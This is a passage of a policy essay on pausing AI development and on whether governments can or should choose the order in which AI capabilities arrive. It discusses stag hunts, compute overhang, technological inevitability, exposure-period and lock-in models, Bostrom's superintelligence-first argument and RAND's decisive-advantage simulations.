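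Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Each side does best by matching the other, so both can settle on waiting or on racing. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side gains by racing whatever the other does. Carlsmith concedes that the hopeful stag-hunt version fails if one side does not believe in the danger, and a president who sees only a race to win may not believe in it.

Even countries that wanted to wait would have trouble checking on each other. Large data centres are visible and depend on specialised chips, but better algorithms are easy to hide. Carlsmith cites an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. A secret project with 10% of the leader's compute would need 3.3 halvings, or a little over two years, to reach the level at which the leader had stopped. With 1%, it would need about four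 and a half years. The estimate ranges from 5 to 14 months per halving, so the 10% project could take anywhere from about 17 months to nearly four years.

Inspections could also help other governments' secret AI projects. To judge whether a new American model is safe, an international body might need to see how it works, and an inspector could pass those details to another government. Carlsmith concludes that a large coalition could probably prevent the most dangerous AI for at least a few years, but doubts it could do so for decades. His greatest worry is that enforcement would concentrate power.

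In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi asks Amodei whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant party joined. The question is useful because fear of rivals is only a reason not to pause alone. Someone who would refuse even a universal pause must have another reason, such as not wanting to delay AI's benefits.

### Unused compute

Another objection is that a pause may create what researchers call an overhang, a reserve of progress that is released all at once. Factories would keep making chips and researchers would keep improving algorithms while nobody trained larger models. At the rate Ho and colleagues estimate, two years of better algorithms would make the same chips eight times as effective. If the stock of chips also doubled each year, the first model after a two-year pause could use 32 times as much effective compute as the last one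 before it.

Developers might then skip several levels of capability that they would otherwise have studied one at a time. The dangerous capability would arrive later, but people might have less time between its first signs and its full strength. That would be worse overall for anyone who needs to see a weak version of a danger before preparing for a strong one.

Carlsmith's step-by-step limits partly address this objection. A regulator could allow only a modest increase in effective compute for each new model, and tighten the limit on chips as algorithms improve. A pause might also slow algorithmic progress itself, since researchers need compute to test their ideas. The objection is strongest against a long halt that ends suddenly. It is weak against the delays of 2026, because six weeks of algorithmic progress at the estimated rate adds only about 13% to effective compute.

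### Lives lost to delay

If AI can save lives, delaying it will lead to deaths it could have prevented. IFP cites a figure from Trefethen of 3.6 million lives saved a year by his whole list of medical technologies. At that rate, postponing all of them by six weeks would lead to roughly 400,000 deaths.

A six-week delay to one company's next model would probably not delay malaria and tuberculosis vaccines by six weeks, because they also need trials, money and manufacturing. The effect on medicine depends on which capabilities people hold back. Refusing to help users design viruses might obstruct some vaccine research, but it would not affect most of medicine. A general slowdown would delay both useful and dangerous work. Amodei wants one, though he also believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years.

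Bostrom, who supplied much of the case for delay, has recently argued against long delays. In a 2026 analysis that Carlsmith discusses, he considers only people alive today and assumes that safe superintelligence would greatly lengthen and improve their lives. He concludes that they should generally accept a delay of a few years at most, even if the initial risk is very high, because many of them would die during a longer wait. The key factor in his model is how quickly waiting reduces the risk.

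Carlsmith replies that about 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75%. Even if safe superintelligence would prevent all of those deaths, delaying it by a year would be worthwhile for people alive today if the delay lowered the chance of AI killing everyone by more than 0.75 percentage points. If it would save only Trefethen's figure of 3.6 million lives, the threshold would be 0.045 points. Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left on average, which gives an annual risk of death of 2.5% and a much higher threshold. Carlsmith thinks 2.5% is too high, and he also objects to leaving future generations out of the calculation.

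Nobody has measured how much a year of safety research reduces the risk, so the comparison cannot show how long to wait. But it does make an open-ended pause hard to justify, because safety research might bring large and fairly easy improvements in the first year and very few in the tenth, while people would still be dying of diseases that AI could help cure. For this reason, Carlsmith disagrees with advocates of restraint who would continue a pause until somebody produced something like a formal proof of safety.

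## The case against choosing the order

Speeding up protective capabilities and delaying dangerous ones both assume that people can change which capabilities come first. Some critics think physics and economics have largely settled the order, so a government that tries to change it will mostly waste its effort. Others accept that governments could change the order but expect them to choose badly, and would rather the effort went into coping with whatever arrives.

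### The argument that the order is nearly fixed

In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) make the bolder claim that humanity will develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order", whatever anyone chooses now. They compare humanity to a stream running into a valley, where barriers can slow the water but not keep it from reaching the valley floor. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all jobs.

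Part of the case against choosing the order is that inventors often reach the same result independently. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France both found the process that still produces the world's aluminium, without knowing of each other's work. Those who make this case see the same pattern in AI. They infer from Nvidia's revenue that enough compute to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.

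Isolated societies also arrive at similar technologies. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had developed separately from Europe for more than 10,000 years, yet both had irrigated farms, currency, the number zero and tax collectors. Barnett and his co-founders conclude that a problem often has only one efficient solution, which every society with that problem eventually finds.

They also argue that societies cannot refuse a technology that is profitable enough. The United States could nearly give up nuclear power because coal and gas did the same job at a similar price. Nuclear weapons had no substitute, and many countries built them despite international efforts to stop them. They don't count human cloning as an exception, because it would take decades to give any country an advantage. They expect that attempts to prevent AI will fail because it would give countries an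 advantage quickly.

Kevin Kelly gives more direct evidence about order in *Convergence*, a chapter of his book *What Technology Wants*. He used a list of 53 prehistoric inventions that arose independently in Africa, in western Eurasia, and in east Asia and Australia. With a statistician's help, he compared the order in which they appeared in each region and found a correlation of 0.93, where 1 would mean identical sequences. Adding the Americas, where 22 of the inventions also arose, lowered the correlation to 0.85.

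Prerequisites explain some of this agreement, since nobody can weave cloth before making thread. Other regularities have no obvious cause. Metalworking does not depend on pottery, but Kelly says metalworking always came later. These cases are the best evidence for a nearly fixed order, because they suggest that something besides strict necessity keeps the order consistent.

### What the coincidences prove

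Simultaneous invention shows that somebody was likely to make an invention within some period, but not which of two inventions would come first, because that can depend on months or even hours. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for a telephone on 14 February 1876. According to Barnett and colleagues, the patent office recorded Bell's as the fifth filing of the day and Gray's as the thirty-ninth, but Kelly says Gray applied three hours before Bell.

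Kelly cites a study by Adam Jaffe of patent disputes over near-simultaneous inventions. In 45% of the disputes, both sides could prove they had a working model within six months of each other, and in 70% within a year. Even in this sample, the two sides could not prove they were within a year of each other in the other 30% of disputes.

Suppose AI is expected to be able to write sound repairs three months after it can write attacks, and that accidents of funding and talent shift each date independently. If each shift follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of six months, repairs will come first about 36% of the time. If the expected gap is two years, that falls to about 0.2%. Accidents can therefore easily reverse the order of capabilities expected months apart, but rarely the order of those expected years apart. If the same advances drive both capabilities, the two dates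 will tend to move together. With a correlation of 0.9 between the shifts, the 36% falls to 13%.

Kelly's correlation of 0.93 also leaves room for the order to vary. If you split an ordered list of 53 inventions into runs of ten and reverse each run, leaving the last three alone, the usual rank correlation between the old and new orders is still 0.93. A figure that high shows that the broad sequence was stable over tens of thousands of years, but neighbouring inventions could have come in almost any order. Nobody in prehistory was trying to change the sequence, so the comparison cannot show how it would respond to deliberate effort.

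Prerequisites also determine less of the order than the image of a single path suggests. If attacking and repairing software both require skill at reading code, that skill must come first, but this does not determine which of the other two comes next. An essay in the magazine Asterisk, which describes a chart of more than 1,550 technologies and the links between them, finds that some inventions appeared long after they became possible. Hourglasses need blown glass, which is about 2,000 years old, but the earliest evidence of an hourglass is an Italian painting from 1338, a few decades after Europeans built mechanical clocks. Older hourglasses may have left no trace, so the actual gap could be smaller.

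Kelly limits the claim to general ideas. During the Second World War, six isolated teams in France, Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States derived the same formula for the critical mass that a chain reaction needs. Four teams largely ignored it as mere theory, two used it in experiments, and one of those two built the bomb. Kelly concludes that an idea becomes less inevitable, and more open to human choice, as people turn it into something specific. By that reasoning, somebody was almost certain to build AI that finds software flaws, but there is no similar guarantee that hospitals will be running repaired software when criminals get that AI.

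The Mechanize essay concedes that people may be able to delay a technology or regulate its use, and denies only that they can forgo it. Putting one capability ahead of another requires only a delay. The essay's argument is therefore much stronger against permanent bans than against holding one capability back for a year while defenders prepare.

### Replies to the fixed-order view

In *Technocalvinism* (2025), Luke Drago, co-founder of the AI company Workshop Labs, compares the Mechanize position to John Calvin's doctrine that God decides before people are born whether they will be saved. Drago accepts that technologies have prerequisites, but argues that people at a given level of technology still choose what to work on, and that nobody needs bigger arrows to build bigger shields.

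Drago answers the Aztec example by pointing to the wheel. The Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but never on carts, although carts pushed by hand would have helped them move goods. This is better evidence about how a technology is used than about whether it is invented, because the Aztecs did have the idea. Drago's other main example is renewable energy, which governments subsidised for years before it could compete with coal. The subsidies brought a substitute forward, but coal had already been polluting the air for a very long time, so the example does not show that protection can arrive before the harm.

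Drago's best objection is that the theory may be impossible to refute. If a society fails to adopt a useful technology, a believer can say that the technology was not decisive, or that the society will adopt it eventually. A theory that can explain away every counterexample cannot predict which of two AI capabilities will appear next year. Drago is less fair when he says Mechanize considers the order entirely predetermined, because Mechanize's essay qualifies the claim with "roughly". But a government can learn very little from this looser claim about capabilities due a few months apart.

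He also notices that Mechanize is trying to change the order. Its essay ends by inviting engineers to help "accelerate the inevitable". If the company can speed up full automation relative to tools that assist workers, the order of those two technologies is not fixed.

Another objection to inevitability is that a few people and events have had enormous effects. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm and did not report an attack. Reporting one might have set off a nuclear war. His decision shows that history can depend on one person, but it did not change the order of any inventions. And if one officer's judgement can redirect history, a government that tries to steer it will have trouble predicting what its intervention will do.

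*Water Above the Ocean*, a reply by a self-described technological determinist, accepts much of the Mechanize view but argues that how an inevitable outcome comes about still matters. According to the essay, Britain was always going to lose its empire, but Canada and Australia became independent slowly and peacefully, while India's independence displaced millions and left hundreds of thousands dead. By the same reasoning, even if the outcome of AI development is fixed, there is still reason to care about how fast AI advances and what people do in the meantime.

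### Adapting to whatever arrives

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject determinism but doubt that governments should choose the order in which AI capabilities arrive. They compare AI to electricity. Electric motors did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise their workers around production lines.

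Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread through the economy over decades for similar reasons. They think its benefits and risks come mainly from how people deploy it, so they give much less weight to the speed of laboratory progress. The same reasoning would make the order of laboratory results less important too. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the premise that advanced AI will spread slowly.

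Even if most organisations adopt AI slowly, criminals may not. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this in a later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), which says that an attacker can cause harm without going through slow organisational adoption. Slow adoption could make matters worse if hospitals take years to start using AI security fixes while criminals use AI attacks immediately.

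To deal with misuse, the two authors rely on resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. They argue that restricting access to powerful models gains a few months at most, because open-weight models follow closely behind, and that one breakthrough in cheap training could eliminate even that delay. Better defences help wherever an attack comes from. Their example is the fuzzer, a program that finds flaws in software by feeding it huge numbers of unusual inputs. Fuzzers have long outperformed people at this and anyone can download them, yet they became mainly defensive tools, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems.

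Narayanan and Kapoor say that the early internet briefly gave attackers such an advantage over defenders that 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites. They think government action could plausibly have reduced the harm.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the damage from AI while holding fixed which capabilities exist and how they spread. In the paper's account, a developer creates a capability, it spreads, and somebody uses it in a way that causes a first harm and then wider damage. Against fraudulent emails written by AI, for example, a company can make staff addresses harder to find, train staff to recognise the emails, and put false documents on its servers so that a thief cannot trust what he steals.

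The order in which capabilities arrive becomes harder to control as training gets cheaper. The computing for GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match its performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more compute than GPT-3, and the number of organisations will keep growing. Controlling what every developer builds is far harder with 29 organisations than with one.

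Bernardi and his co-authors offer adaptation as a complement to controls on AI, and some of their advice changes the order in which groups receive a capability. They recommend staged release and want defenders to have systems that find and fix flaws faster than widely available AI can exploit them. One reason is that some harm may be path-dependent and become permanent before society adjusts. An AI tool that patches hospital software therefore counts as adaptation in their scheme and as differential technology development in Sandbrink and colleagues' scheme.

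The main disagreement is about how much a few extra months would help. Narayanan and Kapoor grant that testing models before release could give defenders more time, and that limits on access might help in the short run. Those months are valuable if hospitals have the money and staff to install fixes, and nearly worthless otherwise. Narayanan and Kapoor also admit that governments have neglected resilience. Building resilience requires legislators and many agencies to work together, whereas a president can restrict a company alone. A government too disorganised to choose the order well may therefore be bad at adaptation too.

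### Why governments might choose badly

The information needed to choose the order well is scattered among many people. Friedrich Hayek made this argument against central economic planning, and Narayanan and Kapoor describe a similar problem with AI. Much of what an organisation knows is tacit, meaning nobody has written it down. They cite a tool from the medical software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in Epic's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so it was partly predicting what doctors already knew.

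An official deciding whether a capability is protective faces the same difficulty on a larger scale. The answer may depend on which machines a hospital cannot switch off for repairs, or on how quickly criminals change their methods. This is another reason to doubt, as Nielsen does, that anyone can classify technologies in advance.

The argument is strongest against detailed plans. A government that doesn't know where the serious flaws are can still pay a bounty for each one reported. Some important knowledge is also concentrated in a few companies, which see what their newest models can do months before anyone else. A government could require them to report what they find.

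Relying on those companies also risks what economists call capture, in which an industry gains control over the officials who should be regulating it. If officials decided which capabilities came first, a company would have a strong reason to present its own product as protective and its rival's as dangerous. It would gain a great deal from a favourable decision, while the losses would be spread thinly across everyone else. Officials might also struggle to check its claims, because AI experts can be hard for governments to hire. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) reports that private pay for these experts can exceed government salaries by orders of magnitude.

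*Water Above the Ocean* predicts that the Teamsters, a union that represents drivers, will resist self-driving cars, that the American Medical Association will fight to keep work in doctors' hands, and that people will die as a result. These predictions are about drivers and doctors, so they are only indirect evidence about AI companies. Capture could also distort spending on adaptation, since companies that sell security software would lobby for that money.

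Governments can also misuse power over companies. Winter and Bullock say that the American government appeared to be abusing wartime and national security powers to punish Anthropic for legal positions it took in a contract negotiation. But they add that the government might need to take the same kinds of action in a real emergency.

### Collingridge's dilemma

A technology is easiest to steer when it is new, but that is also when people know least about its effects. By the time the effects are clear, industries and habits have grown up around it and changing course is expensive. David Collingridge described this problem in 1980, and it is now called the Collingridge dilemma. In AI, a funder might cheaply change the order in which two capabilities arrive by paying for one dataset rather than another, years before anyone can tell which capability will be protective. Once a developer has released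 an open-weight model, people can see what it does but can no longer recall it.

Winter and Bullock give evidence that regulating early and waiting both carry risks. The United States passed a law on home audio recording in 1992, and personal computers made most of it obsolete almost at once. A 2024 California bill, which the governor vetoed, would have covered only models that cost over $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model from a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. But governments cannot wait for certainty, because recruiting experts and setting up secure testing take years.

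They propose building the capacity to act without yet choosing a path. They want governments to require reports from companies on their most advanced models, protect employees who reveal dangers, and pay enough to attract experts. They would spend almost without limit on this, arguing that if AI could change society as much as the industrial revolution did, even a 5% chance that a measure helps would justify its cost. To the objection that officials with new powers will look for reasons to use them, they reply that most of these measures only gather information and that elected bodies can supervise the rest.

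Whether officials should wait depends on how quickly they lose the chance to act. Suppose they would correctly pick the more protective of two capabilities 60% of the time today and 90% of the time in two years. A right choice counts as 1 and a wrong one as −1. Choosing today is then worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and waiting is worth 0.8 multiplied by the chance that officials can still change the order in two years. Waiting is better if that chance is above one in four. If a wrong choice counts as 0 instead, the chance has to be above two in three.

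Governments have more reason to wait when a mistake would be costly and the choice will stay open, as with a large programme of grants, and more reason to act early when a release would be irreversible. Some of Winter and Bullock's measures keep the choice open for longer. For example, they want better protection for models' parameters, because a developer cannot delay a dangerous capability that someone has already stolen. Information alone does not keep the choice open, because a company might report a capability in June that an open-weight model will match in September, which leaves little time to pass a law.

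### What each view would have to concede

If Barnett and his co-founders are right that the order is nearly fixed, supporters of adaptation would have to change little in their position. Narayanan and Kapoor would have to accept that institutions influence how people use AI but hardly influence which capabilities appear next. Resilience would still be worth funding because it helps under any order. Bernardi and his co-authors could still support staged release as a short delay, but they could not count on developing defensive AI before offensive AI. Winter and Bullock would have to give up more, since the power to redirect development would be useless, though the power to control how AI is used would remain.

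Mechanize would have to concede much more if the order is open to choice but governments should mostly adapt. Its founders could no longer say that their only choice is whether to hasten full automation or let others do it. They would have to justify hastening it by its results, which they discuss much more briefly in their essay, promising abundance and medical cures. They would also have to weigh those results against the preparation time that society loses because of their work.

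What supporters of steering would have to concede depends on which critics are right. If the order is nearly fixed, IFP's datasets could make capabilities arrive sooner but could not reverse their order. If governments can change the order but choose badly, IFP could still pay for safer code and pathogen detection, whose benefits are fairly clear, but it should drop the larger ambition of having the United States decide the direction of AI.

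People can also favour adaptation without believing that AI is an ordinary technology. *AI is not normal technology*, a post on LessWrong, rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison but argues that their policy conclusions may be correct, because the West must not slow its defences while its adversaries speed up their attacks. That reason is itself an argument about which capabilities should come first.

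## When the order changes the outcome

Who should choose the order is worth debating only when the order matters, and often it doesn't. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, and another beat one of the best Go players in 2016. The world would look much the same if Go had come first, because neither ability made the other more dangerous or more useful.

The order in which two capabilities arrive changes the long-term outcome if two conditions hold. First, one capability must change how dangerous or useful the other is, as a patch changes what an attacker's tools can do. Second, some of the harm, or some of the advantage somebody gains, must be hard to undo. If the harm is easy to undo, the order affects only what people lose in the meantime. Junk email arrived years before good filters, and people wasted a lot of time deleting it, but the filters then dealt with most of the problem.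 By contrast, later improvements in a hospital's security can't make stolen medical records private again.

Permanent harm alone doesn't make the order matter either. Suppose one technology carries a one-off 10% risk of destroying civilisation, another carries a one-off 30% risk, and neither affects the other. The chance of surviving both is 0.9 × 0.7, or 63%, whichever comes first.

### A model of the exposure period

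A simple model shows how the two conditions work together. It is illustrative, and its numbers are invented. Let *H* be the date when misusers get a harmful capability, and *P* the date when protection is in place. The exposure period is then:

*E* = max(0, *P* − *H*)

The maximum makes *E* zero if protection comes first. Suppose there is a constant yearly hazard *h* of an irreversible disaster during the exposure period. The chance of getting through it safely is exp(−*hE*), so the chance of disaster is:

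1 − exp(−*hE*)

If *h* is 0.2, the chance of disaster is 33% with two years of exposure, 18% with one year, and 0% with none. Bringing protection forward by a year reduces that chance by the same amount as delaying the harmful capability by a year.

Moving both dates by the same number of months leaves *E* unchanged. If criminals get an attacking model in January 2028 instead of January 2027, and hospitals finish their repairs in January 2030 instead of January 2029, the exposure period is still two years. In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom similarly called developments that advance offence and defence equally "neutral from a security perspective", except when responsible countries make them, which would increase those countries' lead over potential enemies. A proportional slowdown, like the earlier half-speed example, does lengthen the exposure period.

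In the model, protection also arrives all at once and works perfectly. If hospitals instead install their repairs at a steady rate over the two years, the average hazard is half as large and the chance of disaster falls from 33% to 18%. An imperfect defence can leave a large risk even if it arrives first. A defence that removes 80% of the hazard leaves 0.04 a year, and over ten years the chance of disaster reaches 33%, the same as after two years with no defence. A weak defence that arrives first may therefore help less than a strong one that arrives somewhat late.

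For most dangers, nobody knows *h*, and it probably isn't constant. Attackers may need a year to learn how to use a new tool, or they may do most of their damage in the first week, before anyone notices. Computer security is unusual because researchers have measured some of the lags between attack and repair.

### Risks of staying and risks of moving

The hazard in this model is what Bostrom's *Superintelligence* calls a state risk, a risk that comes from being in a particular condition and grows with the time spent in it. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* gives the example of asteroids. If nobody tries to deflect them, one of a given size is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. A step risk comes from moving into a new condition, and its size does not generally depend on how long the move takes.

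People facing a state risk have a reason to leave that state quickly. A step risk gives no general reason to hurry or to wait, so the timing should depend on whether the step will become safer later.

Many choices involve both kinds of risk. A town below a weak dam faces a state risk for as long as the dam stays weak. Draining the reservoir to rebuild the dam carries a step risk, because engineers who do it badly may flood the town. Waiting for better engineers makes sense only if their skill lowers the step risk by more than the extra months below the old dam add to the state risk.

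AI creates both state risks and step risks. Hospitals with unpatched software face a state risk once criminals have a model that can attack it. Building the first superintelligence is usually treated as a step risk, because much of the danger depends on whether that system does what its developers intended.

### Superintelligence before nanotechnology

Bostrom argued that superintelligence should come before advanced nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things to atomic precision. In *Existential Risks* he feared that somebody would use nanotechnology to make tiny self-replicating machines that could destroy the biosphere. A superintelligence would speed up all nanotechnology research, which would shorten the "period of vulnerability" between the arrival of the dangerous machines and the development of adequate defences. Nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer.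 The main exception Bostrom allowed was that nanotechnology would help a great deal if it were important to reach superintelligence by copying human minds into computers.

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) argued that people will probably have to take the gamble of superintelligence at some point. If nanotechnology comes first, they face its risks and then, if they survive, those of superintelligence. If superintelligence comes first, they may avoid the risks from nanotechnology altogether. He concluded that the overall risk seemed lowest if people built superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible".

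Some invented numbers show what this conclusion depends on. Suppose that getting nanotechnology first carries a 10% risk of catastrophe and that building superintelligence now carries a 30% risk. Assume too that a superintelligence that turned out well would remove the nanotechnology risk completely. Building it now then gives a 70% chance of survival. If people wait, they have to survive nanotechnology and then a superintelligence with some new risk *s*, so their chance is 0.9 × (1 − *s*). Waiting is better if:

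0.9 × (1 − *s*) > 0.7, which means *s* < 1 − 0.7/0.9 ≈ 0.22

Waiting therefore lowers the total risk only if it cuts the risk from superintelligence from 30% to below about 22%. If waiting doesn't reduce that risk at all, the total risk rises from 30% to 37%.

The case for developing superintelligence first depends mostly on the assumption that it would remove the nanotechnology risk. If it leaves a nanotechnology risk of *r*, waiting is better whenever *s* is below 1 − 0.7(1 − *r*)/0.9. With *r* at 5%, the threshold rises to 26%. With *r* at 10%, superintelligence doesn't reduce that risk at all, the threshold is 30%, and any improvement from waiting is worth having. In his comments on the 2002 paper, Nielsen objects that superintelligence would make matters worse if it helped offence more than defence. If it doubled the nanotechnology risk to 20%, waiting would be better even if *s* rose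 to 37%. But he also finds it at least plausible that using superintelligence to develop protective technologies will turn out to be essential.

The length of the wait matters too, because the danger from nanotechnology is partly a state risk. If the risk is 10% over five years, it is 19% over ten years at the same rate, and the threshold for *s* falls from 22% to about 14%. To justify waiting the second five years, safety research would have to achieve much more in that time.

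The AI Futures Project is now making the opposite bet. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), its researchers believe that people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it down, and they propose delaying it until 2040 so that the world is ready. Suppose the dangers that a safe superintelligence would end carry a combined risk of 0.5% a year. Over fourteen years that comes to about 7%, so the delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk from superintelligence from 30% to below about 25%. That seems a modest goal for fourteen years of research. If the combined risk were 2% a year, the delay would have to cut the risk from superintelligence to below about 7%, which is a very ambitious goal.

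So Bostrom in 2003 and the AI Futures Project in 2026 could accept the same formula. They would disagree about how dangerous the other technologies are and how quickly waiting makes superintelligence safer, neither of which anyone has measured.

### How a small early lead can last

A destroyed biosphere is obviously permanent, but why an early advantage would last needs more explanation, because competitors usually catch up. In 1989 the economist W. Brian Arthur published a model of how small chance events can lead one technology to win a market permanently, which economists call lock-in.

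In Arthur's model, customers arrive one at a time, in random order, and choose between technologies A and B. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B. Each technology becomes more valuable to everyone as more people adopt it, perhaps because its makers learn from experience or because more people write software for it.

Suppose customers choose between two technologies, A and B. Each customer values their favourite at 1 more than the alternative, and each earlier adopter adds 0.1 to a technology's value. Once A is more than ten customers ahead, even customers who prefer B will choose A, so its lead keeps growing. Because customers arrive in random order, one technology will eventually get that far ahead, on average after 121 customers, but nobody can predict which one.

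Giving A five extra customers at the start raises its chance of winning from 50% to about 73%. Giving B five extra customers after A has won may achieve nothing. The winner may be the technology that would have been worse if people had developed both. If earlier adopters did not make a technology more valuable, however, the market would stay split roughly in half and an early push would soon stop mattering.

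Two other economists, Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, doubted that such mistakes are common. The standard example was the QWERTY keyboard, which supposedly survived August Dvorak's later, better layout only because typists had already learned QWERTY. In 1990 Liebowitz and Margolis argued that the evidence for Dvorak's layout was poor and that Dvorak himself had been involved in some of the tests.

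In a 1995 article they accepted that early events often have lasting effects, and that people sometimes regret choices that were reasonable when they made them. They disputed the claim that people often stay stuck with an inferior technology when they know of a better one and could afford to switch, because somebody could make money by organising the switch. For example, the owner of the better technology could sell it cheaply to early customers and recover the loss later. Arthur's basic model leaves this out, because its customers do not look ahead and nobody owns A or B.

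Their reply is persuasive for products whose buyers suffer from the defects, but much less so for protection against harm to other people. If companies settle on an insecure way of connecting AI agents to their computers, many of the losses may fall on patients and bank customers who never chose it, and no seller could charge them for the losses a safer standard would have prevented. But Liebowitz and Margolis also set a useful test for governments. A government could have prevented a bad lock-in only if somebody could have known about the better alternative in time.

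### When a lead in AI feeds itself

In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) similarly asks when one country's temporary lead over another in AI becomes durable. His model has a leader and a follower, which can be countries or alliances, and tracks the gaps between them in AI quality, how widely they use AI, and how much hardware they have to run it.

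The gaps tend to close as the follower copies the leader's technology and builds its own data centres. Several feedback loops can overcome this tendency. Better AI may help the leader build still better AI. Wider use may produce experience that improves the technology, which makes even wider use worthwhile. The leader can also spend its extra income on hardware, so that a shortage of chips holds back the follower more than the leader. Sytsma calls a lead a "decisive economic advantage" when it keeps widening and the follower has no feasible way to restore the balance in time to matter.

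The loop between use and quality has a simple condition. Let *b* be how strongly wider use improves the leader's AI, and *r* how strongly better AI increases its use. Let *c* and *d* be the rates at which the quality gap and the usage gap close if left alone. When hardware is plentiful, the lead grows if:

*br* > *cd*

In one of Sytsma's examples, *b* and *r* are both 0.9 and *c* and *d* are both 0.2. Each gap alone would halve in about three and a half years, but together they grow because *br* (0.81) is far greater than *cd* (0.04). In another example, where AI progress has stalled, *b* is 0.05, *r* is 0.1, and *c* and *d* are both 0.25. The lead disappears because *br* (0.005) is less than *cd* (0.0625).

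Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. In about a fifth of them, the two sides moved back towards equality. In about half, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years, which requires the leader's income to grow about 26 percentage points faster every year. In the rest, the gap widened slowly, and the leader was on average about 30% richer after 20 years.

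The length of the initial lead mattered less than one might expect. When investment adjusted quickly, extending the lead from three months to two years raised the share of runs with hundredfold gaps from 46% to 62%, but the share that returned towards equality barely changed, from 20% to 22%. In this model, a longer head start makes dominance more extreme, but the feedback determines whether the lead lasts.

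These percentages are shares of the sampled cases, not forecasts, and they depend heavily on the ranges Sytsma chose. The parameter that controls whether a quality lead reinforces itself could take any value from −0.30 to 0.50, so it was positive in about five eighths of the runs. Hundredfold gaps appeared in 1,942 of those roughly 2,500 runs, but in only 82, or about 5%, of the other 1,500 or so. The result therefore depends mostly on whether better AI lets a leader improve faster than its rival can copy, which depends on how early AI becomes able to do AI research.

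Whether better AI speeds up further AI improvement also affects how much a late response can achieve. Sytsma tested what happens if the follower acts once the leader's income is five times its own. One package of measures restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and makes it harder to turn income into more hardware. At medium strength, it prevented a hundredfold gap in 67.5% of runs without this feedback, but in only 6% of runs with it. A stronger version prevented the gap in 12% of runs with feedback, or about 25% if the follower acted early. The 67.5% figure comes from only about 80 runs, but the difference between the two groups is very large.

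Sytsma's model leaves out several things that matter for the order of capabilities. It assumes that AI is reliable and can completely replace human workers, and it omits misuse and loss of control. It is also about wealth, but a much richer country may be unable or unwilling to force others to obey it. The model is best used to identify which feedbacks to watch, since a three-month lead with them may matter more than a two-year lead without them.

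### Three paths to advanced AI

Forethought applies the question of order to whole societies and describes three paths. Two have come up already: the "silent intelligence explosion" and "epistemics first", in which tools for judgement and coordination spread early. On the third, the "turbocharged economy", AI systems take on increasingly ambitious tasks and speed up growth across many industries. People learn by trial and error to manage AI agents of roughly human ability. Some people become enormously rich while many others lose their jobs. AI begins rapidly improving itself only later.

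| Path | The world when the most advanced AI arrives | What to prepare now |
|---|---|---|
| Silent intelligence explosion | Much like today's, with the same main institutions | AI that can do safety research, and perhaps a coordinated slowdown |
| Turbocharged economy | Richer and less stable, with AI a major political issue and possibly different groups in power | Laws for AI agents, and ways to keep power balanced and liberal governments relevant |
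| Epistemics first | Better informed and able to coordinate on a large scale, unless the tools mislead people | Ambitious plans for cooperation, and tests of which tools deserve trust |

A plan that suits one path may be wasted on another. Someone who expects the silent path can leave most other problems until after superintelligence arrives. On the epistemics path, Forethought would give less priority to plans that rely on today's ways of making collective decisions, because those may soon change.

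Forethought thinks many people plan for the silent path without saying so, and it is not convinced by two possible reasons for doing this. The first is that AI may advance too quickly for other uses to spread first. Forethought responds that technological progress rarely makes large jumps and that today's systems already seem close to being able to transform some fields. The second is that preparing for the silent path may do an unusual amount of good because few others are doing it. Forethought doubts that people are well placed to help on that path, even though the stakes there are very high.

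These replies make the silent path look less likely, but they don't show that it is unlikely enough to neglect. Even an unlikely jump can deserve most of the preparation if it would be the most dangerous case. Sytsma's results add to this worry, since late intervention did worst when improvements in AI quality led to further improvements. Forethought concedes that focusing on the silent path is not clearly wrong.

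The turbocharged path could also turn out well or badly. Trial and error might leave society richer, less corrupt and better at managing AI. But it might also leave a growing number of people without work and a small elite making the important decisions, and powerful new technologies could lead to wars. Knowing the order in which capabilities arrive would therefore not be enough to predict the outcome.

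### If institutions fail first

*The Order of AI Risks Matters* (2023), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argues that the main danger from AI is social upheaval and possibly the collapse of states, and that this danger comes before superintelligence. An AI that only matched every human expert could be copied into billions of artificial workers. These would overwhelm the institutions people would need to manage whatever comes next. Samuel Hammond, an economist at the foundation, expects something like this. He thinks that if people mishandle superintelligence, it will probably be because they had already failed to adapt to less advanced AI.

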